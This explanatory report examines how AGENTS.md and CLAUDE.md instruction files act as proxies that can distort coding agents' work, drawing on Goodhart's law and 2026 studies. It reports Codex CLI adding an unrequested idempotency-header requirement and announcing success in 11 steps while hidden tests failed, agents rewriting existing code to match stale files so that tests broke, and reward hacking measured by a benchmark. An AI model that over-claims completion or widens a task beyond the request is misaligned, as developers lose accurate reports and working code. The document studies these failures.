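# Proxy optimisation and distortion when written instructions guide AI coding agents

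## What instruction files are and how one can become a proxy

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and work on a software task over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Developers steer these agents with an instruction file, a plain text file in the project that the agent reads at the start of a session. The file is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It might contain the command that runs the tests, the project's naming conventions, or a ban on editing certain folders.

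The intended objective is whatever the developer wants from the work, whether or not any rule states it. This is usually something like software that does its job and that colleagues can still change next year, which is hard to write down and harder to check. A rule covers some small part of the objective that is easy to check, and most of the time a patch (a set of changes to the code) that follows the rule is also one the developer likes. But sometimes an agent can follow the rule exactly and produce worse software than it would have written without the rule. In this report, "distortion" means that outcome. Most of the evidence on whether distortion happens, and how severe it is, dates from 2026.

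### How the file reaches the model

The harness is the program around the model. It supplies the prompts and tools and runs commands, since a language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message to the user instead. A single request from a developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

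According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads AGENTS.md before it does any work and assembles its instructions once per run. Bolin writes that the harness inserts user instructions ahead of the developer's request, as a message with the role "user". A message's role indicates how much weight it should have, and "system" and "developer" messages rank above "user" messages. These instructions therefore have the same formal standing as the developer's request. Each later call to the model repeats the conversation so far, including the instructions, at least until the harness condenses a conversation that has grown too long.

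Claude Code works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the harness joins the text of all the CLAUDE.md files that apply and delivers it as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends hooks to developers who need a guarantee. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, whatever the model decides. If two rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. According to the AGENTS.md format's own website, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence, and an explicit request in the chat overrides everything. But this is a convention that works only if the model follows it.

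### How common the files are and what they contain

On 27 November 2026, public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub held about 1.4 million AGENTS.md files, up from roughly 20,000 fifteen months earlier. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, got both figures from GitHub's code search, leaving out archived projects and forks (copies of other projects). Because a large project may keep one file for each of its parts, Sharma also counted the repositories with an AGENTS.md at the root, or top level, and found 719,000. The search also found 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, and slightly more repositories have a CLAUDE.md at the root than have an AGENTS.md there.

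Many of those repositories are small or personal. For projects that other people use, a better source is *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), which checked all 22,854 recently active repositories with at least 1,000 stars (a user's mark of interest) that GitHub returned for thirteen programming languages. In October 2026, 26.3 per cent of them had one of the two files at the root, and among the 89 with the most stars the share was 59.6 per cent. Both counts cover files that exist, and neither measures how often an agent works in those projects. The choice of file name matters less than it did, because Claude Code has read AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026.

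The files are short, with a median of 818 words according to Zarzycki, although a tenth of projects exceed 3,000. Nearly all of them, 98.2 per cent, contain at least one rule. On average, about half of a project's statements are rules, 30 per cent are descriptions, and the rest point to commands or other documents. The most common specific subjects are checking the work before declaring it done (49.7 per cent of projects have a rule on this) and writing tests (48.2 per cent). More than three quarters of projects forbid something, but prohibitions make up only 15.8 per cent of the binding statements in an average project. Language models labelled the statements, and a human reviewer coded sixty of them for comparison. The labels matched 82 to 83 per cent of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43 to 50 per cent of the time on its broad subject. The finding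 that nearly all projects have rules is therefore solid, but the ranking of subjects is much less reliable.

Older formats look similar. *Agent READMEs* (2025) collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories, 687 of them in the format that GitHub Copilot reads. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2026) sorted rules for the code editor Cursor from 401 repositories into project information, conventions, general guidelines, directions about the model's own behaviour, and examples. One of their sample rules tells the agent to use the zod library for all validation of incoming data. A developer who writes this rule presumably wants to keep bad data out of the program, but an agent could follow it by using zod to write a check that accepts anything.

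Vendors encourage checkable rules like these. Anthropic advises developers to write instructions "concrete enough to verify", and recommends "Run `npm test` before committing" over "Test your changes". The concrete version is easier to follow and audit, but it is further from what the developer cares about. An agent that runs `npm test` on a project whose tests never touch the new code has followed the instruction without testing its changes. I do not think this makes the advice wrong, since a vague rule that the model ignores is useless. But the more closely an instruction file follows the advice, the more of it consists of proxies for what the developer wants.

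### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy stands in for the intended objective and is easier to state or check. Goodhart's law describes how proxies fail. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

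*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines this more precisely. Let s be a possible state of the world, which for a coding agent means a possible finished patch. G(s) is how well the patch serves the true goal, and M(s) is how well it scores on the proxy. Whoever is in charge cannot compute G, so they accept any patch with M(s) at or above a threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

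"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal. Take the rule "keep functions short", which a developer writes to get readable code. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so an agent that picks the patch with the shortest functions is partly selecting code that is short for some other reason, such as missing error handling. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the code outside the range where the rule and the goal were seen to agree. Functions of 25 lines may well read better than functions of 200, but functions of two lines scatter the logic over so many places that nobody can follow it. In *causal* Goodhart, the agent changes the measure without changing what made it a good sign, as when it splits a long function into three arbitrary pieces and leaves the tangled design as it was.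 *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different goals, such as an agent that tries to get its patch accepted by cramming several statements onto each line because it expects the reviewer to count lines.

These variants have standard illustrations outside coding. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training language models against an automatic judge of quality, illustrates causal Goodhart with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, the judge may come to favour length, and selecting the answers it scores highest then yields longer answers that are no better. The same paper left out adversarial Goodhart because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy, but it warned that later models might be able to.

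The causal variant looks like the most relevant to instruction files, because an agent writes its own patch rather than choosing among existing ones, and it can write the part that satisfies the rule directly. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the most blatant form of this, in which a teacher who wants better results changes the grades. Noise and extremes matter less where a rule is either kept or broken, since a rule like "no new dependencies" has no extreme to push towards. Adversarial Goodhart needs the strongest assumption, that the agent's aims conflict with the developer's, and the other variants don't depend on it.

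### In what sense an agent optimises a file

Manheim and Garrabrant add that the size of a Goodhart effect depends on how much optimising power is applied to the proxy. But nobody trained the model on this project's AGENTS.md. The model first reads the file when the session starts, and reading it doesn't change the model's weights. It is therefore unclear what is doing the optimising and what is being optimised.

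An instruction file can become a proxy partly because of how models are trained. Companies train them to follow instructions, so they tend to do what a file says. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out that the objective a company specifies for training is already a proxy for what it wants. They argue that training does not produce a model that fully satisfies even that objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and the search for the best settings stops short. Their example is an image classifier that has learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail when an insect appears against another background. Similarly, if visible compliance and good work mostly went together in training, a coding model may have learned the habit of visible compliance. This is a guess by analogy, and Maier and colleagues offer no experiment on coding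 agents to support it.

Within a run, the agent optimises in a more ordinary sense. The sample file on the AGENTS.md website includes an instruction to fix errors "until the whole suite is green", meaning until every test passes. According to the site, agents will try to run the checks in the file and fix failures before they finish. In the loop that Bolin describes, this instruction leads to a search in which the agent edits, runs the check, reads the output and edits again, perhaps dozens of times, until the rule looks satisfied. The check gives feedback along the way, a little like the extra rewards of reward shaping in training. An instruction such as "keep the design clean" gives no such feedback, so the agent's effort within a run goes towards whatever returns a pass or a fail.

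Instruction files can also be tuned across runs. Somebody edits the file, has an agent attempt a set of tasks, and keeps the edit if the score goes up. The score is then the proxy, and the individual rules are whatever wording happened to raise it. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, separates the true quality of a piece of work, which in practice nobody can compute, from the evaluator, the score that a system optimises in its place. Akhbari also separates improvement within a run from improvement that carries over into the next, and cites systems that rewrite their own harness code and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. Such a loop could easily change an instruction file too, and agents already write a growing share of the edits to these files.

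Goodhart's law applies most literally to tuning, which repeatedly selects versions of an instruction file by their score. A developer who writes a file by hand without measuring results faces less of this risk, but still depends on what the model learned about compliance in training and on what it does when a check keeps failing.

### Following the rule and serving the objective

Compliance means doing what a written rule says, whether or not the work turns out well. There are therefore four possible combinations of compliance and result. The table shows them for the rule "do not add new dependencies" (outside libraries) and a task that involves reading dates.

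| | Intended objective served | Intended objective harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule followed** | The agent uses a library that the project already has, and the dates come out right. | The agent writes its own date reader to avoid a new library, and it gets time zones wrong. *Distortion.* |
| **Rule not followed** | The agent adds a well-tested library, and the dates come out right. *Disobedience that helped.* | The agent adds an abandoned library with a security hole. *Disobedience that did damage.* |

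Developers who complain that an agent ignores their CLAUDE.md are describing the bottom row. The remedy there is to improve compliance with clearer wording, a shorter file or a hook. The same remedy makes things worse in the top right cell, because the agent's obedience caused the harm. Measuring compliance alone can't distinguish between the top two cells.

A single run in the top right cell does not establish distortion, because the agent may have followed the rule but got the time zones wrong for unrelated reasons. Showing that the rule caused the error requires a comparison with the same agent on the same task without the rule. Even if the agent does worse on average with the file, following the rule may not be the cause. A long file takes up space in the prompt and may distract the model whatever its contents.

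Overhead has no cell of its own. Suppose the agent writes its own date reader, gets everything right and spends twice as many tokens (the units of text by which vendors charge) as it would have spent with a library. The result is the same, but the bill is higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar distinction mathematically. Under their weak Goodhart's law, optimising the metric further is useless for the true goal, and under the strong law it is harmful. Which law holds depends on the discrepancy between metric and goal. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a "long tail"), heavy optimisation tends to find them, and harm becomes more likely. Their theorem concerns what happens as optimisation continues indefinitely, which is far from the situation of one agent working under one rule, so I would borrow the distinction without expecting the theorem to predict any particular case.

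What counts as harm also depends on the developer. A company may ban new dependencies for legal reasons and care more about the ban than about time zones. The rule is then part of the intended objective, and an agent that follows it does what the company wants, even if the result is worse in other ways. An outsider often cannot tell whether a rule is part of the objective or only a proxy for it. The agent can hardly tell either, since Zarzycki found that 74.0 per cent of the binding statements in these files come without a reason.

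### A toy example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the date task has eight intended behaviours and the agent has written two patches. Patch A adds a library, meets all eight behaviours and breaks the rule. Patch B uses hand-written code, meets three of the eight and keeps the rule. Suppose also that the agent gives weight w to compliance and weight 1 − w to the task, with w between 0 and 1, and prefers the patch with the higher total. Compliance counts as 1 if the patch keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it.

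- Patch A: w × 0 + (1 − w) × 8/8 = 1 − w
- Patch B: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 3/8 = 3/8 + 5w/8

The agent prefers B when 3/8 + 5w/8 is greater than 1 − w. Collecting terms gives 13w/8 > 5/8, so w must exceed 5/13, or about 0.385. At w = 0.3, A scores 0.70 and B about 0.56, so the agent submits the patch that works. At w = 0.5, A scores 0.50 and B about 0.69, so it submits the patch that fails on five of the eight behaviours. The agent can choose B even when it gives most of the weight to the task, for example 60 per cent (w = 0.4).

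If B falls short of A by a share d of the behaviours, the agent prefers B once w exceeds d/(1 + d). Had B met 7 of the 8, a weight of just over 0.11 would have been enough. In this model, the weight on compliance needed to make the agent prefer B rises with the loss of quality, which is a reason to expect minor distortion to be more common than severe distortion.

If the candidates also include a patch C that meets all eight behaviours and follows the rule, the distortion disappears, because C scores 1 at every value of w. Distortion in the model requires a conflict between rule and task, or at least an agent that stops looking before it finds a patch that satisfies both.

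No one has measured such a weight in a coding agent. There may be no single number to measure, and a model that reads a rule may not be adding up weights at all. But an experimenter can observe which patch the agent submits when the rule is in the file and which it submits when the rule is absent.

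## An idempotency rule that cost one agent a third of its score

In October 2026, a rule about retried web requests lowered the score of OpenAI's Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, by about a third. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) had four coding agents work on the same small projects with and without an instruction file that contained the rule. The scores came from hidden tests of the finished code, which the agents never saw. Codex CLI passed 99.0 per cent of the tests without the file and 67.7 per cent with it. The other three agents' scores barely changed.

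### Four agents and three arms

Dhuri built twenty small web services with Flask, a Python framework, for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. The main file of each has 57 to 123 lines. Each project has a three-step task, and each step builds on the code from the previous one. The task texts describe behaviour, such as which addresses the service answers and how it formats amounts of money, and leave the implementation to the agent. Dhuri wrote the hidden tests from the task texts before any agent ran. Each project has 5 to 12 of these tests at the final step.

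The experiment has three conditions: no file, a rules file of 278 words, and a neutral file of 280 words that contains no checkable rule. The neutral file is a placebo that adds about the same amount of text to the prompt as the rules file. Claude Code worked through all twenty projects. Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode (an agent program, here with a DeepSeek model) are compared on twelve. Each agent attempted each project once per condition.

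The rules file gives the agent the role of a senior engineer on a regulated financial and healthcare system. Such an engineer would recognise most of the rules, including exact decimals for money, time zones on every timestamp, and slow salted hashes for passwords. One of the rules concerns idempotency.

### What an idempotency key does

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, unlike turning it up by one degree. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, explains why this matters on the web. Suppose a program sends a POST request, the usual way to create something on a server, and the connection times out. The program can't determine whether the server carried out the request. If the request was a payment, sending it again may charge the customer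 twice.

An idempotency key solves this. The program generates a unique value and sends it in a header, a labelled line that travels with the request. The server stores each value, and if the same one arrives again, it returns the earlier result instead of repeating the work. Jena and Dalal add that if a server's documentation says a key is required, the server should return an error for any request without one. A server that requires a key therefore rejects requests from every program that doesn't send one.

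### From the rule to the failing tests

The rule begins "Any handler that can be retried (webhooks, payment calls) is idempotent". A handler is the code that answers a particular kind of request, and a webhook is an automatic message from one service to another. Under the rule, the handler must also require a key from the caller and check it before doing anything. Two other lines in the file affect how an agent reads this. The agent must resolve an ambiguous requirement by choosing "the strictest reading consistent with the task", without inventing scope, and it must implement exactly what each task asks.

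In one of the access-control projects, the first step is to add a way to issue API keys, which are passwords for programs. A caller could retry that request and accidentally create a second key, but the request is neither a webhook nor a payment. The rule applies only if the words in brackets are examples rather than limits, and the line about strictness supports that reading. Codex CLI made the idempotency header required. It mentioned this in its final message and reported that all 17 tests passed. The hidden tests sent requests without the header, and only one of the three tests for that step passed.

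Codex CLI's score fell in 6 of its 12 projects. In all six, its messages mention the added idempotency requirement, and in some of them it attributes the requirement to the repository's rules. These messages are the evidence for the mechanism, since nobody can directly observe why a model chose one reading over another. They fit the failures well, because the hidden tests never send the header.

### The size of the loss

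The table shows the percentage of hidden tests passed at the final step. The last column compares each agent with itself on the same projects.

| Agent | Projects compared | No file | Rules file | Neutral file | Change with rules file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 | −1.4 |
| Codex CLI | 12 | 99.0 | 67.7 | 100.0 | −31.2 |
| Gemini CLI | 12 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
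| OpenCode | 12 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.9 | −2.4 |
| All four | 56 | 98.2 | 90.9 | 97.0 | −7.7 |

(Gemini CLI's averages differ although its paired change is zero, because they cover slightly different sets of projects.)

Codex CLI scored perfectly with the neutral file, so the extra text alone is unlikely to explain its lower score with the rules. Something in the content of the rules caused the drop. The other agents' scores changed by only a few points, which is probably ordinary variation between runs, since Claude Code did worst with the neutral file, which gave it no rule to follow.

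Four projects, none of them a payments project, account for more than four fifths of Codex CLI's loss. It passed fewer than half of the hidden tests in each. Of the other two projects, it lost 4 of 8 tests on the one that handles payments and 1 of 9 on the other. In services this small, many tests may call the same handler, so one compulsory header can fail most of a suite even if the rest of the code is sound. The fall of 31.2 points therefore overstates how much of the code was wrong. It is a fairer measure of the errors callers would get if they sent requests as the task described them.

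Codex CLI also used about 24,000 more tokens per project with the rules file than with the neutral file. With no file, it used about 292,000 on average.

### The same rule under a friendlier measure

A month earlier, the rule had seemed to work. In *Specification Before Generation* (2026), Dhuri gave five models fifty single-turn coding tasks, with and without a 267-word preamble that contains the same idempotency rule word for word. Twelve of the tasks concerned idempotency, which gave 60 answers with the preamble and 60 without. An automatic checker flagged handlers that could be retried but had no protection against duplicates. It found them in 32 answers without the preamble and 2 with it.

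The checker looks for almost exactly what the rule demands. Dhuri did not test whether the code worked, and *Specification Before Generation* acknowledges that it therefore cannot rule out a trade-off between fewer defects and working code. The later study found such a trade-off for one agent. The two results are compatible because the earlier tasks included payment webhooks, for which the rule was written. But a team that judged the file by the checker alone would have adopted it without noticing the problem.

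Dhuri's checkers raised 31 flags across all three arms of the agent study, and all were false alarms. The rules had nothing to fix, so the study measured no benefit that could offset Codex CLI's loss.

### Reports of success

With the rules file, Codex CLI took 36 steps (twelve projects of three steps each). In 11 of them, it announced that the task was finished and that its tests passed, although most of the hidden tests failed. Dhuri calls this an over-claim. In the main experiment, agents given no file or the neutral one claimed completion 137 times and never over-claimed.

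All 11 over-claims come from the four worst projects, because the second and third steps inherited the header from the first. They result from four bad decisions, which is weaker evidence than 11 separate failures would be. The count also depends on how often an agent claims completion. Codex CLI did so in 74 of its 108 steps across the three arms and Claude Code in only 18 of 180, so Claude Code had far fewer chances to over-claim.

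Codex CLI ran its own tests before every final message, and it accurately reported that they passed. But it had written the code and the new tests from the same reading of the rule, so the tests could only show that the code matched that reading.

This differs from the failure that *SpecBench* (2026) measures. In that benchmark, the agent can see tests that cover features one at a time, but a hidden set combines the features as a real user would. *SpecBench* uses the gap between the two scores to measure reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the job. An agent with a large gap has fitted its work to the visible tests. Codex CLI could have produced its 11 reports without doing this, and a developer who read only the reports would have had little reason for suspicion, because they named the new header but did not mention that it went beyond the task.

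Hidden tests can mislead too. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library and scored the results with 222 hidden tests. They also audited whether each result was a library at all, because a passing score may not show that an agent delivered what the user requested. In Dhuri's study, by contrast, a failing score may not show that Codex CLI disobeyed the developer.

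### How much weight the result can bear

Dhuri wrote the rules file, the tasks and the hidden tests, and did not plan the clash between them. Where the file and a task conflict, the tests follow the task. Dhuri's model solutions add no idempotency key to the handlers in question, so the tests reflect one reading of the rule, and Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's reading is also defensible. A company that wanted keys on every handler that creates something would have preferred Codex CLI's code to the other agents' code. That company would presumably also want callers to know about the requirement, and Jena and Dalal say that a server must publish its idempotency rules. The task texts contained no such rules, and callers had nothing else to go on.

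Dhuri pre-registered the study, depositing the hypotheses, verdict rules and analysis code before the run. One prediction was that the rules file would lower the pass rate across all four agents by no more than five percentage points. The measured change was −7.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −13.4 to −2.6. The interval excludes zero, so there was some loss, but it spans the five-point limit, so the registered verdict is "inconclusive". Without Codex CLI, the change is −1.3 points, with an interval that includes zero.

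Nobody had predicted that only one agent would score lower, so the result for Codex CLI alone is exploratory, and its interval is wide (−53.2 to −11.3). Chance is still a poor explanation, because the agent added the requirement in six separate projects and scored 100 per cent with the neutral file. One run per project is too few to estimate how often it would add the requirement again. The result also comes from one version of the program and one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which Codex CLI used by default instead of the model named in the registration.

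Dhuri did all the rating alone. This matters more for the over-claims, which Dhuri identified by reading the messages, than for the pass rates, which come from running the tests. Dhuri first read the messages with the arm hidden, but three of the eleven over-claims revealed the arm by citing the repository's rules or instructions.

### When a standing rule meets something else

In a second experiment, the same version of Codex CLI, running a different model, put a standing rule ahead of working software. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 Python projects whose instruction files specified one convention while all the existing code used another, then asked for a new feature. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those. In one case, it replaced a component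 called Column with plain text constants, as the file specified, and the original tests could no longer find Column.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction but the code as tool output, which models are trained to give less authority than instructions. They added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the model to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The rewrites stopped, and the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent across Codex CLI and Claude Code.

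Rank can't settle Dhuri's clash in the same way, because Codex receives both the instruction file and the developer's request as user messages. The convention that an explicit request overrides the file doesn't help much either, because the developer didn't mention headers in the request.

Agents can follow a written rule without harm. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also used a small Flask service, with hidden tests that accept either of two styles of code. When all the existing code used one style and a written rule gave priority to the other, agents produced working code in the requested style in 59 of 60 trials. Without guidance, they never did. The rule did no harm because the tests accepted both styles, whereas in Dhuri's projects no patch could both require the header and pass tests that omit it.

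Some clashes are visible in the file itself. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes an automatic search that flagged 28 conflicts between instructions. A manual check confirmed 16 of them. One file told agents to put new components in two different folders. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports a subtler case. One rule required the agent to dispose of every object of a certain kind after use, and another forbade disposing of one such object. A code review caught the conflict, and the developers narrowed the first rule. Neither method would reliably have caught Dhuri's clash, because the idempotency rule does no damage until a task involves something retriable that is not a payment.

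### A proxy or an ambiguity

Codex CLI's failure could be a case of proxy optimisation. The rule is a proxy for the goal that a repeated request should not do its work twice, and the agent satisfied the rule's wording at the expense of what the task required. This is close to extremal Goodhart, because the rule names webhooks and payments, but the four worst results came from other kinds of service.

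A more mundane explanation is that the file was ambiguous, and Codex CLI chose one reading while the tests assumed the other. Either way, the file made the result worse, and both explanations describe distortion if the hidden tests capture what the developer wanted. Better wording would fix an ambiguity, but it wouldn't stop an agent that favours whatever is easiest to check from doing the same with another rule.

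The evidence leans towards the rule being ambiguous. Three other agents read the same words and prioritised the task. There is also no sign that Codex CLI knowingly accepted a loss. Its own tests didn't reveal one, whereas the agent in the earlier toy example knew what it was giving up to comply.

But the file also included instructions to implement exactly what the task asked and not to invent scope. Codex CLI followed the concrete, testable instruction instead of these vague, untestable ones. An agent that did this consistently would be optimising a proxy, but a single case doesn't show that Codex CLI does.

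Changing the wording would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the rule said it covered only webhooks and payments, an agent that had just been resolving an ambiguity should stop adding the header elsewhere. A file could also pair a vague demand for extra caution with a concrete rule that asks for less. An agent following the line about strictness would take the cautious option, while an agent drawn to checkable rules would follow the concrete rule.

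Rerunning the hidden tests with the header added to each request would show what else, if anything, was wrong with the code. Anyone could do this without new agent runs, because Dhuri has published every patch and every hidden test. If Codex CLI's services then pass, the whole loss came from their unrequested rule that each request must include the header.

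## Expert rules, random rules and the removal of single rules

Dhuri traced one agent's loss to one rule. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked more generally which rules help and which do harm. They collected 679 rule files from GitHub, containing 25,532 rules, and ran Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times. They report that random rules helped the agent as much as rules chosen by experts, and that only prohibitions helped individually. The paper appeared in April 2026 as "Do Agent Rules Shape or Distort?", and in the revised version of May they advise developers to write prohibitions and to be wary of positive directives. The evidence for this advice is weaker than one would expect from so many runs.

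### Eight sources of rules

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a flawed but widely used set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects. Each patch must pass hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues kept 58 tasks that the agent had solved once or twice in three tries, because they could learn little about rules from tasks that it always or never solves. In their screening runs, rules made no difference to the tasks they left out. The results therefore describe tasks that the agent already solved about half the time.

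In the first experiment, the agent attempted each task once under each of eight conditions. In the table, "gained" counts tasks that the agent failed without rules and solved with them, and "lost" counts the reverse. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the rules had no effect.

| Rules in the file | Solved, of 58 | Per cent | Gained | Lost | p |
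|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 50.0 | | | |
| Random | 37 | 63.8 | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| Curated by experts | 37 | 63.8 | 14 | 6 | 0.115 |
| Popular | 35 | 60.3 | 18 | 12 | 0.361 |
| From the wrong domain | 34 | 58.6 | 15 | 10 | 0.424 |
| From the matching domain | 33 | 56.9 | 11 | 7 | 0.481 |
| In shuffled order | 33 | 56.9 | 13 | 9 | 0.523 |
| In their original format | 33 | 56.9 | 15 | 11 | 0.556 |

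No single gain is statistically significant at p < 0.05, and a test of all eight conditions together shows no significant difference (p = 0.697). Zhang and colleagues rely instead on a sign test. All seven conditions with rules beat the condition without them, and the chance of a fair coin landing heads seven times in a row is 1 in 128 (p = 0.008). They also report an average gain of 14 points, but the average over all seven conditions is 9.6, and only the two best gained as much as 14.

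### Seven comparisons with one baseline

These seven comparisons all use the same no-rule run, so unlike coin tosses, they are not independent. If the agent was unlucky in that run, all seven comparisons favour rules. If rules do nothing and the eight conditions differ only by luck, the no-rule condition has a one in eight chance of coming last (ignoring ties). This probability, 0.125, is sixteen times the reported 0.008.

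The no-rule run probably scored low by chance. In the second experiment, the agent solved 60.3 per cent of the same 58 tasks without any rules, equivalent to six more tasks than in that run. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to variation between runs, noting that the higher figure averages three seeds (repeated runs), while the lower one comes from a single attempt per task. The 10.3-point gap is at least as large as five of the seven reported gains. Measured against 60.3 per cent, the curated and random rules are two tasks ahead, the popular rules are level, and the other four conditions are behind.

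Such variation is normal for coding agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on the full benchmark, in which an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development tasks, two runs of the same model under the same conditions gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks, even with the randomness setting at zero.

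The set of 58 tasks is much smaller, and Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because their results were inconsistent. If the agent's chance of solving a task is one third or two thirds, two identical runs will disagree 4 times in 9, or on about 26 of the 58 tasks. With rules added, the result differed on 16 to 30 tasks. Random variation could therefore explain these counts without any effect of the rules, although the true chances may lie further from one half than the screening suggested, which would make disagreement rarer.

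The finding that expert and random rules perform about equally well is no more secure. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their own tests can detect differences of about 15 points, so their experiment would probably miss a 10-point advantage for expert rules.

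### Up to fifty rules, and rules of one kind

The second experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50, and the pass rate stayed roughly level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers can include up to 50 rules without harm. However, the level pass rate is also evidence against a benefit. If having rules raised the pass rate by ten points, that increase should have appeared between no rules and the first few.

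In the third experiment, the agent received ten rules, either all of one type or of mixed types. It solved 63.8 per cent of the tasks with rules about tools and process, 62.1 with the mixture, 60.3 with safety rules, 56.9 with code style rules and 53.4 with architecture rules. The best and worst results differ by six tasks, the same as the gap between the two no-rule results, and a test across the five types again found no significant difference (p = 0.549). The agent did slightly worse with safety rules, the type closest to prohibitions, than with process rules, which mostly require it to do something, so this experiment does not support the advice to prefer prohibitions.

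### The priming hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that random rules succeed through priming, in which a list of rules about programming nudges the model to work more carefully, whatever the individual rules say. Earlier research on prompts makes this somewhat plausible, since it found that language models can respond more to the format of a prompt than to its meaning. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to stop polishing the wording of their rules, which would make sense if priming explains the gains.

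Their main argument is that random, shuffled, wrong-domain and unconverted rules all produced similar gains. But all four gains are measured from the same low baseline, so they would look similar even if the rules did nothing. Chance also accounts for the no-rule score of 60.3 per cent and the flat results from 0 to 50 rules, which the priming hypothesis doesn't easily explain. The evidence therefore favours chance as the explanation for most of the 13.8 points, though an experiment of this size can't rule out that priming adds a few points.

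Testing for priming requires a placebo, such as the neutral file that Dhuri used. That file did not raise the agents' scores, but they were already too high to rise much. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing full rule files with a single sentence such as "follow best practices". If one sentence did as well as fifty rules, and both clearly beat several runs without rules, priming would be a much stronger explanation.

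### Removing one rule at a time

In their fourth experiment, Zhang and colleagues wrote 18 rules of good practice and tested them on 35 tasks. With all 18 in the file, the agent solved 23 tasks, or 65.7 per cent. The researchers then removed one rule at a time. They counted a rule as helpful if the score fell by more than five percentage points without it, and as harmful if the score rose by more than five.

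| Rule removed (shortened) | Form | Change in tasks solved | Verdict on the rule | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | Prohibition | −7 | Helpful | 0.016 |
| Do not install new dependencies | Prohibition | −3 | Helpful | 0.508 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | Prohibition | −2 | Helpful | 0.688 |
| Eleven other rules, each removed alone | 2 prohibitions, 9 directives | −1 to +1 | Inert | 1.0 |
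| Preserve backward compatibility | Directive | +3 | Harmful | 0.508 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | Directive | +4 | Harmful | 0.289 |
| Read existing test files | Directive | +5 | Harmful | 0.227 |
| Follow the existing code style | Directive | +5 | Harmful | 0.180 |

All three helpful rules are prohibitions and all four harmful ones are positive directives. This polarity pattern is behind the paper's title, but it leaves out the eleven inert rules. Two of those are prohibitions, one against adding type stubs, documentation or formatting changes and one against changing the build or test configuration. Removing either of them gained a task. So three of the five prohibitions helped, and only four of the thirteen directives did harm. Even if the results are taken at face value, the other nine directives made no difference.

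Only the ban on refactoring has a statistically significant effect. The agent lost seven tasks without it and gained none. But among 18 rules with no effect, chance would produce up to about one result with a p-value below 0.05, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this one would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The other changes mix gains and losses. For example, the reported p-value for the code style rule implies that the agent gained seven tasks and lost two without it.

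The p-value for the polarity pattern as a whole is 0.029, because three "helpful" labels assigned at random among the seven labelled rules would fall on exactly the three prohibitions one time in 35. This result depends on the five-point threshold, which on 35 tasks means a difference of two tasks. At seven points, the ban on modifying unrelated files loses its label and the probability rises to one in 15. At ten points, only one prohibition and three directives keep their labels, and the probability is one in four. A test that uses all 18 results without a threshold gives a p-value of about 0.13. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and ask for replication with other agents, but their title omits this caution.

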